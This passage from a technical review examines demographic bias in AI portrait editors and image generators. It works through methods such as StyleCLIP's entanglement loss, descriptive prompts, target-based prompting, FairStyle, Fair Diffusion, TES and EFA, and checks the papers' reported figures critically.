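A high false-match rate for a group means that the network tends to give different people in that group similar embeddings, so the identity loss could protect them less. Suppose ArcFace gives two White strangers a similarity of 0.05 and two Indian strangers a similarity of 0.20. Replacing a White man's face with a White stranger's would produce an identity loss of 0.95, but the same failure for an Indian man would produce a loss of only 0.80. Restoring the Indian man's face would therefore reduce the loss by less.

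This may not happen in practice. These false-match rates are measured between people in the same group, while an unrequested edit may move a face from one group towards another. ArcFace could be poor at telling two Indian men apart and still register a large difference when an Indian man's portrait starts to look White. Tanjim and colleagues report only averages over all their source pictures, so we can't tell whether the correction protected some groups better than others. An auditor could test this by lightening portraits from each group by the same measured amount and comparing the identity losses.

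Brightening an under-exposed portrait might also raise the identity loss, even if the person looks the same to a human viewer. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a US government evaluation of face-recognition systems, notes that a system is more likely to fail to match two pictures of the same person when photographs of dark-skinned people are under-exposed.

Hats and glasses seem to be less of a problem. Nair and colleagues found similar face-recognition scores for people with and without them, at least with the network they used. A hard hat alone should therefore not raise the identity loss much.

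### Predicting which attributes will change

The gradient-based correction resists every change to a face, including changes that the user wants. *Predict, Prevent, and Evaluate* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced a more selective method for StyleCLIP's trained mapper. The method predicts which attributes an edit is likely to change by accident and penalises changes to them.

The prediction starts with a list of facial attributes. Xu and colleagues obtained many of these by having BERT, a language model, fill in the blank in phrases such as "a face with … eyes". For each prompt, CLIP then ranks a collection of celebrity portraits, and the method keeps up to 100 of the best matches. It looks for attributes that are common in these portraits but not in the collection as a whole:

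score = rank among matching portraits / min(rank among all portraits, 40)

A low score suggests that the attribute is linked to the prompt. For example, an attribute that ranks 3rd among the matching portraits and 30th overall scores 0.1. If it also ranked 3rd overall, it would score 1, because it would be common everywhere. The cap of 40 limits the advantage of attributes that are very rare overall. The method selects the 10 attributes with the lowest scores.

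The predictions include demographic attributes, such as "white skin" for "grey hair" and "male" for "with wrinkles". The first prediction means that CLIP often detects grey hair and white skin together in these photographs, not that a user who asks for grey hair wants lighter skin.

To discourage such changes, the method adds an entanglement loss to the mapper's usual training objective:

entanglement loss = average of [CLIP distance(original, attribute) − CLIP distance(edited, attribute)]²

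The loss averages the squared differences over the 10 attributes. Squaring penalises a change in either direction, so making someone look less male adds as much to the loss as making them look more male. Xu and colleagues give this loss a weight of 100 because the changes in CLIP distance are small. If all 10 distances change by 0.02, the loss is 0.0004 and the weighted penalty is 0.04.

They then used CLIP to measure how much closer each picture had moved to the requested attribute and to the unrequested ones:

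| Prompt and attribute | StyleCLIP | With the entanglement loss |
|---|---|---|
| "Grey hair": grey hair (requested) | 0.4878 | 0.3519 |
| "Grey hair": white skin (unrequested) | 0.2641 | 0.0644 |
| "With wrinkles": wrinkles (requested) | 0.3679 | 0.1341 |
| "With wrinkles": male (unrequested) | 0.1008 | 0.0035 |

The unrequested changes fell sharply, but so did some of the requested ones. The requested effect fell by 64% for wrinkles and by 84% for earrings (from 0.4575 to 0.0712). These falls are hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' statement that the requested effect weakened only slightly.

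Xu and colleagues' method also weakens the intended edit, so they increase the edit strength afterwards. If every change grew in proportion, restoring the original amount of grey hair would raise the change towards "white skin" from 0.0644 to about 0.09, a third of StyleCLIP's 0.2641. Restoring the wrinkles would raise the change towards "male" to about 0.01, a tenth of the original. Xu and colleagues also show pictures at increasing strengths in which the other attributes stay nearly constant. These pictures are better evidence than a single comparison at default settings because they address the possibility that the method merely weakens edits.

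The main weakness is that the same model predicts the attributes, supplies the loss and measures the result. If CLIP can't recognise a change in someone's appearance, the method will neither prevent it nor count it. Xu and colleagues also tested hair, make-up and other facial attributes, but no occupations. The method might predict "male" and "beard" from a carpenter prompt, which would be useful, but a collection of celebrity portraits has few examples of carpenters.

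The method also can't separate attributes that StyleGAN can only change together. Unlike the gradient-based correction, it makes demographic assumptions, since it can protect skin tone or gender only if its list of attributes includes words for them.

### Describing the person in the prompt

Current editors can follow much longer instructions than StyleCLIP can, which allows a remedy without optimisation. *Evaluating Demographic Misrepresentation in Image-to-Image Portrait Editing* (Seo, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a version of the 2026 audit described earlier, puts a description of the person before the requested edit.

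Vision-language models wrote the descriptions from the source portraits, covering skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive features such as wrinkles or glasses. For a Black woman in her thirties, the editor was instructed to keep her deep brown skin with warm undertones, round face, broad nose, full lips and braided hair. The descriptions left out words such as "Black" because they might trigger the associations that the remedy is meant to prevent.

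Seo and colleagues compared 500 edits with and without a description, keeping the source portrait, editor and settings the same. For FLUX.2-dev, the vision-language judges' race-change scores fell by these amounts:

| Race in source portrait | Fall in race-change score |
|---|---|
| Black | 1.48 |
| Indian | 1.23 |
| Latino | 1.08 |
| Southeast Asian | 0.88 |
| Middle Eastern | 0.79 |
| East Asian | 0.56 |
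| White | 0.06 |

These figures can't be averages over all of FLUX.2-dev's edits in the sample. The seven reductions average 0.87, but the average score without a description was 1.62 on a scale that starts at 1, so it could fall by at most 0.62. The paper's appendix mentions rerunning cases in which the person had visibly changed, so the table may cover only those, but the main text describes a sample of all edits.

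Human raters saw a much smaller improvement. Across the three editors, their average scores fell by 0.14 for race change, 0.17 for gender change and 0.43 for edit success. All three scores run from 1 to 5, so measured as distance above 1, race change fell by about 31%, gender change by about 38% and edit success by about 16%. The descriptions therefore seem to do more than weaken the edits, although these percentages treat the steps of the rating scale as equal.

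Agreement between the human raters was low, with a Fleiss' kappa (agreement beyond chance among several raters) of 0.09 to 0.28. The rating page also displayed the source person's demographic labels, which may have influenced the answers. The paper gives two descriptions of the skin-tone question, one in which a score of 3 means no change and another in which 1 does. This inconsistency makes the reported fall of 0.12 in the skin-tone score hard to interpret and weakens the earlier comparison between human and model ratings of skin lightening.

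The remedy helped Black portraits more than White ones, and Seo and colleagues see this as evidence that editors drift towards White appearance unless the prompt prevents it. They reject the explanation that White portraits had no room to improve, because the editor occasionally changed those too. But FLUX.2-dev changed the apparent race of White portraits so rarely that they had very little room to improve. The difference in improvement arose largely because the editor had changed Black portraits more to begin with, so the baseline rates are stronger evidence of a drift.

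The lower edit success may come partly from what the descriptions include. In the example above, the full text also included an instruction to keep the woman's colourful headwrap, which could conflict with a request to show her in a surgeon's cap. Similarly, an instruction to preserve greying hair or wrinkles could conflict with a request to change someone's age. Leaving clothing and any feature the user wants to change out of the description might recover some of the lost edit success.

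The same approach would be hard to use with StyleCLIP's global directions. If the description appears in both the target text and the neutral text, most of it cancels out in the subtraction, so it doesn't preserve the person's appearance. If it appears only in the target text, StyleCLIP will treat "deep brown skin" as a requested change and may darken the skin.

Seo and colleagues themselves object that the remedy unfairly burdens users, who have to specify features that an editor should preserve by default. The burden is also unequal, because a White user can usually leave the description out, while a Black or Indian user who does so is much more likely to get back a picture of someone who looks different. Software could write the description automatically, as it did in the experiment, but the description's quality would then depend on how accurately the vision-language model describes people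 from each group.

### Newer identity-preserving editors

Developers have also designed newer editors to preserve a person's identity, but few have published useful results by demographic group. *TimeMachine* (2025) presents an editor that changes a person's age while preserving their identity. In a test on 400 celebrity portraits, which a model sorted into four demographic groups, the editor had the highest identity similarity of those compared for every group. This doesn't show that it preserved identity equally well across groups.

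*Envisage* (2026) describes an editor that previews the results of cosmetic nose surgery. The paper reports the ArcFace similarity between the original and edited faces by skin tone. The average was 0.872 for 35 people with medium skin and 0.879 for 23 with medium-dark skin, but 0.793 for the next darker category, which had only four people. Nobody in the test had either of the two darkest skin tones on the scale. Even with more people, ArcFace similarity alone couldn't show whether the editor or the face-recognition network caused the difference.

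Better preservation came with weaker edits when a remedy was added to an existing editor, but the much larger study by Nair and colleagues shows that one editor can do better than another at both. In their second photograph collection, Nano Banana had the smallest average loss of face similarity, 22.3%, and the highest score for carrying out edits, 77.4 out of 100. Qwen-Edit lost 44.8% of the similarity and scored 74.0. The two measures overlap somewhat because the edit score also takes unrequested changes into account.

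Nano Banana also preserved likeness fairly evenly in that collection, with gaps of at most 2.2 percentage points between women and men and between light and dark skin. But in the test with mixed instructions, it made far more unrequested edits to dark-skinned men than to any other group. A face-recognition network can recognise a man about equally well after an editor has straightened his hair or changed his beard, so an identity loss based on such a network may do little to prevent these changes.

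## Balancing who appears in generated images

An auditor testing how an image generator draws "a doctor" from scratch has to compare the demographic mix across many pictures with a target. The choice of target can determine whether the generator looks biased.

### Choosing a target

Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, present a system that asks the user to declare a target before it generates anything. The target can be equal shares, figures from official statistics or a mix the user sets. They measure how far the pictures are from the target with:

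alignment error = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of group *i* in the pictures and *q*ᵢ its share in the target, so a perfect match scores 0. Suppose a generator draws 100 doctors and 80 of them are men. Against a target of equal shares, the error is:

(0.80 − 0.50)² + (0.20 − 0.50)² = 0.18

Now suppose that men make up 60% of doctors in the workforce (an invented figure). Against that target, the error is:

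(0.80 − 0.60)² + (0.20 − 0.40)² = 0.08

The same pictures look less than half as biased. The error also doesn't show the direction of the gap, since 40 men would score 0.08 against the workforce target too.

Giving each listed group an equal share of the images requires no data and ensures that every listed group appears. It also works for prompts such as "a smiling person", for which there are no statistics. However, it is difficult to decide which groups to list, and the choice changes the shares. If White, Black, Asian and Indian are listed separately, each gets 25%, but merging Asian and Indian raises White and Black to a third each. Equal shares could also mislead readers if the images illustrate a news report about who works in a very unequal profession.

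Workforce statistics would suit that report better, but they reproduce existing inequality in the pictures and vary by country. Nizam and Davis's system gets the figures from a language model, GPT-4o, along with sources and a confidence score. In their example for "doctor", the figures were 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% "Other". A set of 50 pictures would then include about three Black doctors and nearly ten people labelled only "Other", which doesn't specify an appearance for the generator to draw. GPT-4o's figures may also be wrong, as Nizam and Davis acknowledge.

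Even accurate statistics can be a bad target. For "a person suspected of a crime", Nizam and Davis used equal shares of skin tones rather than arrest records, because arrest records partly reflect how the police operate.

Users can set a mix that fits the place and purpose. A publisher in Nairobi, for example, has no reason to base its images on US employment figures. But users could also set a target that excludes people. As a stress test, Nizam and Davis asked for high-status workers who were 80% Black, 10% Indian, 5% White and 5% Asian. Of the 50 pictures, 43 showed the darkest of the six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, and none showed the two next-darkest types. The pictures matched the target closely, but almost all the dark-skinned people had the same skin type.

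Demographic statistics are usually broken down by race, but an auditor can measure only how the people in generated images look. Nizam and Davis's main test set a target of equal shares for the racial groups that GPT-4o listed, but compared the results with equal thirds of light, medium and dark skin. A generator could therefore meet the racial target perfectly and still miss the skin-tone target.

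### What two commercial generators drew in early 2026

In Balestri's February 2026 audit of neutral prompts, where the user sets no target, a classifier labelled 96.4% of the people in the 3,200 images as White (95.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 96.9% for GPT Image 1.5). It labelled nobody in Gemini's 1,600 images as Black or Asian, and in GPT's it labelled 38 people as Black and six as Asian. Measured against equal shares of the audit's five racial categories, the combined alignment error is 0.73, close to the 0.80 for a generator that draws only one group.

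Pooling the generators' images makes their opposing gender skews look much smaller. Women appeared in 93.7% of Gemini's images and men in 70.6% of GPT's, but the combined set is 61.5% women. An audit should therefore score each generator separately.

The skin-colour figures are less certain. Only four of GPT's 1,600 images were measured as falling in the three darkest Fitzpatrick types, yet the classifier labelled 38 people Black, so at least 34 of them had skin that measured as light or medium. Either the classifier mislabelled them or the colour correction made their skin look lighter than it was. The audit used the versions available on 28 January 2026, and later versions may give different results.

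### Example images instead of the word "doctor"

StyleGAN-NADA normally retrains StyleGAN along a direction defined by text, but it can use three to five example images to define the direction instead. The direction then runs from the average embedding of the generator's current pictures to that of the examples. In the results Gal and colleagues show, this removed the male skew for doctors and the female skew for nurses.

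Whether it works depends on who is in the example images. Suppose we score each man as +1 and each woman as −1. *FairStyle* (Karakas, Dirik and colleagues, 2022) found that a StyleGAN2 face generator drew men in 42% of its pictures, an average of −0.16. Two male and two female doctors average 0, so the direction would still push the generator slightly towards men, by 0.16. Two men and three women average −0.20, which leaves almost no push. To avoid changing the gender mix, the examples should match the generator's existing mix. The generator would then keep drawing about 42% men, which may not be the target.

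With so few examples, the generator can also learn features that the examples happen to share. If all the doctors wear glasses or have light skin, the direction will include those features. Such coincidences are common, because four random people have a one in eight chance of all having or all lacking any given feature that half the population has.

### Shifting StyleGAN's style channels

FairStyle balances the faces that StyleGAN2 generates, and it does this without text for simple attributes such as eyeglasses. To find the style channel that controls eyeglasses, it raises and lowers each channel on 128 random faces and picks the one that most changes an eyeglasses classifier's score. It then adds a constant to that channel for every face, adjusting the constant after each batch until half of the faces have glasses.

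Karakas and colleagues had no suitable classifier for ethnicity, so they used CLIP instead. They first used it to find which style channels to change, given a text prompt such as "a black person". They then used it to label each face according to whether it matched that prompt better than an opposing one.

The table shows the distributions before and after. Each attribute had its own debiased generator:

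| Attribute | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 42% | 50% |
| Eyeglasses | 20% | 50% |
| Young | 70% | 50% |
| Smiling | 56% | 50% |
| Black | about 2% | 50% |
| Asian | about 12% | 50% |
| White | about 67% | 50% |

The "before" figures for ethnicity and all the "after" figures are conversions, because Karakas and colleagues report these results as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from an even split. For an attribute with share *p*, this is:

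*p* ln(*p* / 0.5) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*) / 0.5]

For "black", it fell from 0.603 to 0.000008. Shares of 1.8% and 98.2% both give 0.603, so the table is based on the assumption that Black and Asian faces were minorities and White faces the majority.

Splitting images evenly between people who have an attribute and people who don't is a strange target for ethnicity. The generator balanced for "black" produces images of Black people half the time, and the one balanced for "asian" produces images of Asian people half the time. No single generator could meet all three ethnic targets unless many faces counted as belonging to more than one group.

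Adding the same constant to every face creates a further problem. To raise the share of Black faces from 2% to 50%, the shift has to bring the typical face to the point where CLIP's label changes. Many faces may therefore look ambiguous, even though the labels divide evenly. CLIP's scores are also unreliable for images optimised against them, so human raters or a separate classifier should confirm the near-perfect result.

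Combinations of attributes can also be unbalanced. Before debiasing, 15% of the pictures showed men with glasses and only 5% showed women with glasses. To correct this, FairStyle makes the shift in the glasses channel depend on the value of the gender channel, and vice versa. The KL divergence from an equal split across the four gender and glasses groups fell from 0.2495 to 0.0002.

The method is fast: balancing one attribute took 2.25 minutes on average, and balancing two together took 4.2 minutes. Image quality fell only slightly, as the Fréchet inception distance (FID), for which lower is better, rose from 14.11 to 14.72.

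Karakas and colleagues suggest using the debiased generators in other applications, but doing so in a portrait editor would be risky. A latent code that reproduced someone's photograph in the original StyleGAN2 would produce a face with the added shift in the debiased version. The editor would have to invert the photograph again with the debiased generator, and any association in CLIP's text direction would remain.

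### Changing the prompt or steering the output

Diffusion models take a prompt for every picture, so a system can vary who appears by changing the prompt. Nizam and Davis do this by naming a group in each prompt. To draw 50 doctors split equally among five groups, their system writes five versions of the prompt, such as "a doctor who is Asian", and generates ten pictures from each. The method doesn't need access to the model's internals and adds less than half a second for each new prompt.

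ITI-GEN adds learned token embeddings to the prompt instead of written words. Token embeddings are the numerical form in which a text encoder receives words. ITI-GEN learns them from reference photographs of each group so that the generator draws similar people. This can help with attributes that are hard to describe in words, such as a precise skin tone, but each attribute requires reference photographs and training.

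Fair Diffusion steers the picture while the model removes noise, without changing the prompt. Its developers register a concept and its bias, such as "nurse" and gender. When the concept appears in a prompt, the system adds guidance towards one gender for a chosen share of the pictures. In the doctor example, where the generator draws 20% women without steering, steering half of all pictures towards women would give 60% women, and steering 37.5% would give equal numbers. Steering every picture, half towards each gender, doesn't require knowing the original share. Both approaches work only for occupations that the developers have registered.

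Nizam and Davis compared the three methods on 30 occupations with Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion. These are the alignment errors for skin tone, where 0 means equal thirds of light, medium and dark:

| Method | High-status jobs | Moderate-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.179 | 0.122 | 0.087 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.344 | 0.274 | 0.388 |
| Fair Diffusion | 0.077 | 0.009 | 0.170 |
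| Target-based prompting | 0.023 | 0.027 | 0.039 |

ITI-GEN made the balance worse because it produced mostly dark-skinned people for every kind of job. Nizam and Davis suggest that captions rarely mention light skin, so the model responds more strongly to requests for dark skin than for light skin. Fair Diffusion worked well except for low-status jobs, where the model already generated many dark-skinned people and the steering added more.

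The baseline error of 0.179 that Nizam and Davis report for high-status jobs looks too low. They also report that 69% of the people in these jobs had Fitzpatrick Type II skin, which counts as light, and that fewer than 2% had dark skin. Those shares imply an error of at least 0.227. Correcting the baseline would make their method's improvement larger.

*Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* ranks the two older methods in the opposite order. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, ITI-GEN reduced a measure of gender imbalance from 0.73 to 0.39 and racial imbalance from 0.54 to 0.31. Fair Diffusion barely changed either measure, with 0.79 for gender and 0.50 for race. The two studies used different models and occupations, and one measured skin tone while the other measured race. In both, the researchers ran the competing methods themselves and found their own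 the best overall. Neither ranking is reliable evidence of how the methods would perform on another generator.

### Using CLIP guidance to balance the pictures

The same July 2026 paper uses CLIP guidance to reduce bias, although CLIP guidance is the source of many of the problems in StyleCLIP. Its method, Text Embedding Steering (TES), leaves Stable Diffusion unchanged and adjusts the prompt's text embedding separately for each image.

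TES first assigns each picture a target gender. It generates a quick preview of each one, ranks the previews by their CLIP scores for "male" and "female", and divides the ranking in half. If 80 of 100 pictures of doctors show men, the 50 that look most male get a male target and the other 50 get a female target. Only 30 pictures then have to change if CLIP ranks them correctly, whereas assigning targets at random would change about 50. The ranking works only for a batch, so a single picture would need a different rule.

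As the model removes noise, TES repeatedly estimates what the finished picture will look like and adjusts the embedding to lower this loss:

total loss = λattr × attribute loss + λprof × [1 − cos(picture, original prompt)] + γ‖Δ*e*‖²

The middle term keeps the picture close to the original prompt, and the last one penalises large changes Δ*e* to the text embedding. The attribute loss compares the CLIP score for the assigned target, *s*(target), with the score for the opposite description, *s*(opposite):

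attribute loss = −ln { exp[*s*(target)/τ] / (exp[*s*(target)/τ] + exp[*s*(opposite)/τ]) }

The temperature τ determines how much small differences in the scores affect the loss. For example, if τ = 0.01 and the picture scores 0.22 for "a female person" and 0.24 for "a male person", the fraction is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. Swapping the two scores raises the fraction to 0.88 and lowers the loss to 0.13.

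A diffusion model determines the broad structure of a picture early, so TES makes one small correction near the start and then most of its changes between 10% and 50% of the way through generation. Before 10%, the estimated picture is too noisy for CLIP to assess, and changes after 50% mainly affect details.

The researchers generated 100 pictures for each of six occupations and repeated the test five times. They used FairFace, a classifier independent of CLIP, to label the people:

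| Model and attribute | Imbalance before | Imbalance after |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, gender | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, race | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, gender | 0.73 | 0.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, race | 0.54 | 0.14 |

Because the labels did not come from CLIP, these results are much better evidence than FairStyle's results for ethnicity. It is less clear whether the pictures still show the right occupation. Their average CLIP score for matching the prompt stayed about the same, but the middle term of the loss directly raises that score. Without that term, the score fell from 30.1 to 28.7.

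Another test used a different wording of the prompt, with apparently good results. However, its "before" figures for Stable Diffusion 2.1 are identical to those for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in the main comparison, so the baseline may come from the wrong model.

On an RTX 4090 graphics card, TES increased the time per picture from 3.19 to 37.29 seconds and the memory required from 3.59 to 9.87 gigabytes. At that rate, 100 pictures of doctors would take about an hour instead of five minutes. *AutoDebias* (Cai, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) instead uses CLIP's scores to retrain the generator once, but it is designed to remove associations that an attacker has planted.

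### Changing the person but not the surroundings

Balancing who appears in generated images can introduce a new stereotype elsewhere in the picture. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, tested existing methods with the prompt "face of successful man with his house". The methods produced more images of Black and Indian men, but some of those images showed run-down houses. Counting only faces would have shown an improvement. Nizam and Davis did not test for this side effect, so their low alignment errors do not rule it out.

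Entanglement-Free Attention (EFA), a method by Park and colleagues, is designed to change only the person. It works on cross-attention, the part of a diffusion model that determines how strongly each word affects each area of the picture. EFA adds the words for a demographic attribute, such as "a female person", and a small network predicts how strongly they should affect each area.

To train the network, Park and colleagues generated about 2,000 pictures for each gender or race and used another model to mark where the people were. In one training task, the network receives a noisy picture of a woman with a prompt for a man, and has to restore the woman. A penalty discourages it from using the added words outside the marked area. In another task, the prompt is already for a woman and the penalty applies everywhere, so the network learns to leave the picture unchanged. After training, EFA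 no longer needs the marked areas and picks an attribute at random for each new picture.

The test covered 36 occupations with 160 pictures each. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, EFA reduced the gender imbalance from 0.71 to 0.06, on a scale where 1 means that everyone has the same gender. The average share of the more common gender fell from about 86% to 53%. This is about as even as random selection allows, since 160 fair coin tosses would typically give an imbalance of about 0.06 too. The result is less certain because CLIP assigned the gender labels.

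EFA also preserved the backgrounds much better than its competitors. Interpret Diffusion, the competitor with the lowest gender imbalance (0.26), had a background similarity of 17.2 decibels, compared with 32.5 for EFA, so the squared differences between pixels were roughly 34 times smaller with EFA. A version that balances gender, race and age together raised the time per picture only from 3.69 to 3.98 seconds. EFA works less well when the original model draws an unclear face, because the network then has trouble finding the area to change.

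### When the prompt already names a gender or ethnicity

A user who asks for "a female doctor" has settled the question of gender, and a system that balances gender should leave that choice alone. The tests described in this section mostly used prompts that left the balanced attribute open, so they do not show how often a method would override the user. The way each method works suggests what would happen if it were balancing gender:

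| Method | Likely effect on "a female doctor" |
|---|---|
| StyleGAN-NADA with example images | The finished generator takes no prompt, so the user has to choose a woman from its output |
| FairStyle | The same, unless the user adds a text-guided editor |
| Target-based prompting | The language model has to notice "female", or it may write a contradictory prompt |
| ITI-GEN | The learned addition for men would contradict the prompt |
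| Fair Diffusion | The rule for "doctor" could steer the picture towards a man |
| TES | Half of a batch would get a male target, while the term for the original prompt would favour a woman |
| EFA | The picture would stay much the same if the random choice is "female", but could become a man if it is "male" |

The risk is especially clear for EFA, because its training teaches it to draw a woman when the prompt specifies a man, and vice versa. This helps when "doctor" merely suggests a man, but it is a fault when the user has asked for one. Prompts that name an attribute other than the one being balanced are safer. In the example with the successful man, EFA changed only his race.

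The same conflict arises with ethnicity. A system that balances race could turn "a Black doctor" into a White one, which would be worse than doing nothing. As with embedding projection, the system needs to check which attributes the prompt specifies and balance only the others. A list of words such as "female" and "Black" would catch the simplest cases but miss "a nun" or "a father with his newborn son", where the gender is just as clear.
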